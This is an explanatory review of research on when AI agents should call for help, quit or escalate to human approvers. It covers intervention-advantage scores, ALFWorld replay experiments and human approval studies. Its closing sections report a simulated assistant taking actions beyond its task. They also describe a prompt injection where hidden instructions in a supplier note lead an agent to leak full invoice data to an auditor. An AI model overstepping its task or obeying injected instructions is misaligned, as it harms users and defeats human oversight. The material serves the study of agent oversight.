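Suppose the purchasing agent has an 82% chance of failing on each of two invoices. It can't find the order for the first because it's filed under the supplier's former name, which the manager remembers. The second is missing the page with the amounts, and nobody at the company can pay it until the supplier sends that page. The manager can solve only the first problem, so calling her about the second would waste her time. But if the agent calls whenever the failure score passes a threshold, it will call her about both invoices or neither.

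Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, separate the chance that an agent fails if it continues from the gain that help would bring. Let $h$ be the agent's run so far, $Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$ the average utility if the agent carries on, and $Q_i(h)$ the average utility if it gets help of type $i$. The advantage of intervening is

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

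A failure score estimates only how likely the agent is to fail if it continues without help. Suppose, as in one test, that the agent receives 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, and loses 0.05 for calling for help and 0.01 for each further step. Suppose also that it has two invoices to process, each needing ten more steps, and that help would complete the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time.

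| | First invoice | Second invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.10 = −0.74 | 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.10 = −0.74 |
| Call for help | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.05 − 0.95 − 0.15 = −1.05 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of help | 1.39 | −0.31 |

The agent should call for help on the first invoice and quit on the second. A positive advantage over continuing doesn't always justify a call. If help completed the second invoice 30% of the time, calling would be worth −0.55, which is 0.19 better than continuing but still worse than quitting.

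### Trying every option from the same point

Ordinary logs show only what followed the action an agent took. To observe the alternatives, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulation in which a program can repeat a run exactly. Two small agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, attempted household chores within 20 steps. The team replayed each run to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. From there, they tried letting the agent continue to the end, handing the run to the simulation's expert planning program, and having the agent quit.

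Each decision rule was measured by its regret, which is the utility it lost compared with the best option at each point. If handing over yields a utility of 0.80, quitting 0 and continuing −1.05, a rule that quits has a regret of 0.80 and a rule that continues has a regret of 1.85. Each option was run only once, so luck affected some outcomes, but repeating the runs five times at 72 points changed the best option at only three of them.

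The team then trained simple models to predict different quantities from 26 facts about the run so far, such as the step number, the type of chore and the agent's stated confidence. Only the training target changed, while the facts, the type of model and the method of setting thresholds stayed the same. The last row couldn't use that threshold method because its rule compares two predictions, not a single score against a threshold.

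| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 | 0.095 |

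Using the utility of handing over as the target, instead of failure, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The advantage, which is the utility of handing over minus the utility of continuing, was a slightly worse target because it doesn't indicate when to quit. An advantage of 0.19 can mean that help is worth −0.55 and continuing −0.74, or that help is worth 0.89 and continuing 0.70.

A version of the failure score predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But where it was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of the points and quitting at 48%, and the two kinds of point were mixed all along the scale. Even thresholds chosen using the test outcomes left a regret of 0.275. At the points spread over the run, always handing over had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the failure score's 0.295.

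Recalibrating the agents' stated confidence didn't reduce regret. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 after the team chose new thresholds. (This figure comes from pooled data, so it isn't comparable with those in the table.) Recalibration can still improve a rule with a fixed threshold, such as "call the manager above a 50% risk", but it can't make the score separate failures that help can prevent from those it can't.

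### A stronger model as the helper

The expert in these tests had access to the simulation's own planner, which no real helper would have. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a live test on 300 new ALFWorld chores, with GPT-5.4 as the helper. They compared two programs that chose, after each step, whether to let the agent continue, hand the chore to GPT-5.4 for good, or quit. One program used the failure score. The other used the facts about the run directly and was trained on the outcomes of all three options.

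| Rule | Handed over | Completed | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Trained on all outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The second program called for help less often and completed more chores. It also completed more than GPT-5.4 did by taking over every chore after the first step, so some chores evidently went better when the small agent kept working. But the second program's average utility was barely above the −0.010 that an agent would get by quitting after one step. The test also doesn't separate the effect of better handovers from the effect of quitting at better times.

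### Weak help and harmful help

The benefit depends heavily on the helper. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the helper took the next three correct actions and then returned control to the agent, and training on all outcomes lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K's maths problems, the helper was the same model checking its own answer with a calculation, and regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, where the model checked its answer with a search, regret fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a drop that could be due to chance.

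Zhang and colleagues then recalculated the GSM8K results as if the helper always supplied the right answer, and the reduction in regret grew from 0.028 to 0.127. The helper's mistakes had probably limited the original gain. On HotpotQA, the same change raised the reduction only from 0.043 to 0.052.

If the helper is always right, though, the agent's probability of failure is enough to decide whether to call for help. These tests awarded 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.5 for a wrong one and 0.10 for a call for help. If the agent fails with probability $p$, continuing is worth $(1-p) - 0.5p = 1 - 1.5p$ on average, while calling for help is always worth 0.9. Calling is therefore better whenever $p$ exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. The gain that remained in the recalculation must therefore reflect how well each program estimated and used that probability.

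Help can also ruin work that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted risk passed 60%, a program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% or less. For GLM-4.7, the best version of the intervention did not change the success rate.

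Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening raises the success rate if $pr > (1-p)d$, which means

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of Qwen3-8B's failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. At those rates, it would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, so in 1,000 tasks the intervention would rescue about 107 runs and ruin about 62. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warning raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot's rates are rough because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks per attempt. They also partly reflect chance, since an agent that repeats the same tasks without the intervention will fail some it completed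 before and complete some it failed.

Waiting is sometimes better than helping or quitting. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and Chen, 2026) finds that agents can recover from errors by themselves, and proposes a method to predict which errors need help. With real payments, however, a company can't always wait to see whether the agent corrects itself.

### When the helper is a person

In all these experiments, the helper was a program, a model or a known right answer, and success meant completing the task. A manager who is asked for approval also decides whether the company wants the task done at all. The manager has the authority to refuse the ordinary-looking invoice from an unknown supplier, where a helper that only completes tasks adds nothing.

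The harm from a mistake also varies. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Suppose two payments each have a 2% risk of going to the wrong account, and a €10 review by the manager would catch half of such errors. If the bank can't recover a €10,000 payment, the review prevents €100 in losses on average. If a regular supplier would return the money and the mistake would cost only €20 in paperwork, the review prevents €0.20 in losses on average.

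In principle, the formula for the advantage can include all this if the company puts a value on unauthorized payments and lost money. But the company can't make a payment, observe the result and then go back. It would have to estimate the value of a review from the manager's judgments of past requests, and people's judgments differ. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three people labelled 156 scenarios according to whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Pairs of labellers agreed in 74% to 80% of the scenarios about whether the agent should act. Their agreement score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for this decision and 0.44 for the exact label. A detector fitted to one manager's labels may therefore work less well for her deputy.

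Labels can also come from records of what users do. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) collected 400 web sessions in which users could step in while an agent worked. Proprietary general-purpose models were poor at predicting when users would step in, and fine-tuning on the sessions made predictions 61% to 63% more accurate than the base models' predictions. However, these records show when people chose to step in, which isn't always when they needed to.

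The best time to ask also depends on how much work an error would undo. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) decided when to place checks during a task by calculating the expected time to confirm, find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. Among 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The calculation didn't use an uncertainty score.

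### Human tests of uncertainty triggers

No published experiment appears to have sent an agent's requests to human approvers because of high perplexity, embedding distance or semantic entropy, and then measured the approvers' decisions. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing perplexity. The researchers gave 30 programmers model-written code that contained errors, and highlighted parts of it in two ways.

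| Highlighting | Average time | Unit tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Tokens the model found improbable | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Tokens that programmers would probably edit | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, but programmers were significantly faster with the second kind of highlighting than with the first. In one task, the improbable token was a function's name, which was fine because many names would have worked equally well. The error was a 1 that should have been −1. As in ALFWorld, a score based on what the helper would need to do worked better than one based on the model's own uncertainty. The comparison gave the second method an advantage, though, because the team had watched other programmers correct exactly the same code.

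There is little evidence on whether low stated confidence is a good trigger for calling help. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) had a language model judge information extracted from clinical-trial documents, and people checked its 40 least confident decisions. They upheld 35, so one check in eight found an error. They also upheld all 24 decisions in a random sample, but that sample is too small to show that the trigger missed few errors. In a dice experiment in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), escalating the 10% of cases with the lowest stated confidence was indistinguishable from escalating cases at random.

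### What people approve

Other studies show how people respond to requests, whatever triggered them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. For one group, a language model chose which actions to send to participants for approval. It sent ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A group that had to decide on all 18 actions approved the same seven 40% of the time.

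Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm even though nobody had requested it. Excluding that call, the first group still approved 40%, including 18 of 44 requests to read bank transactions. If reviewers stop 54% of the bad requests they see, and the detector has 45% recall, they stop only 24% of all bad requests.

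Approval can also become a habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants by disguising a dangerous command as a routine prompt, they caught it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 89%.

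Experience with AI may make reviewers more reliable. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, when the AI deferred to clinicians, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Overall, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 55% of the time, compared with 62% on their own, though this difference could be due to chance.

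The information a reviewer sees can matter as much as the choice of requests sent to her. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make it copy the full invoice data into a report. It then asks to send the report to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks unusual.

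In their experiment, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

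The last version of the screen showed that the attachment contained raw invoice data and linked to the steps that had put it there. The advantage over the full log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.
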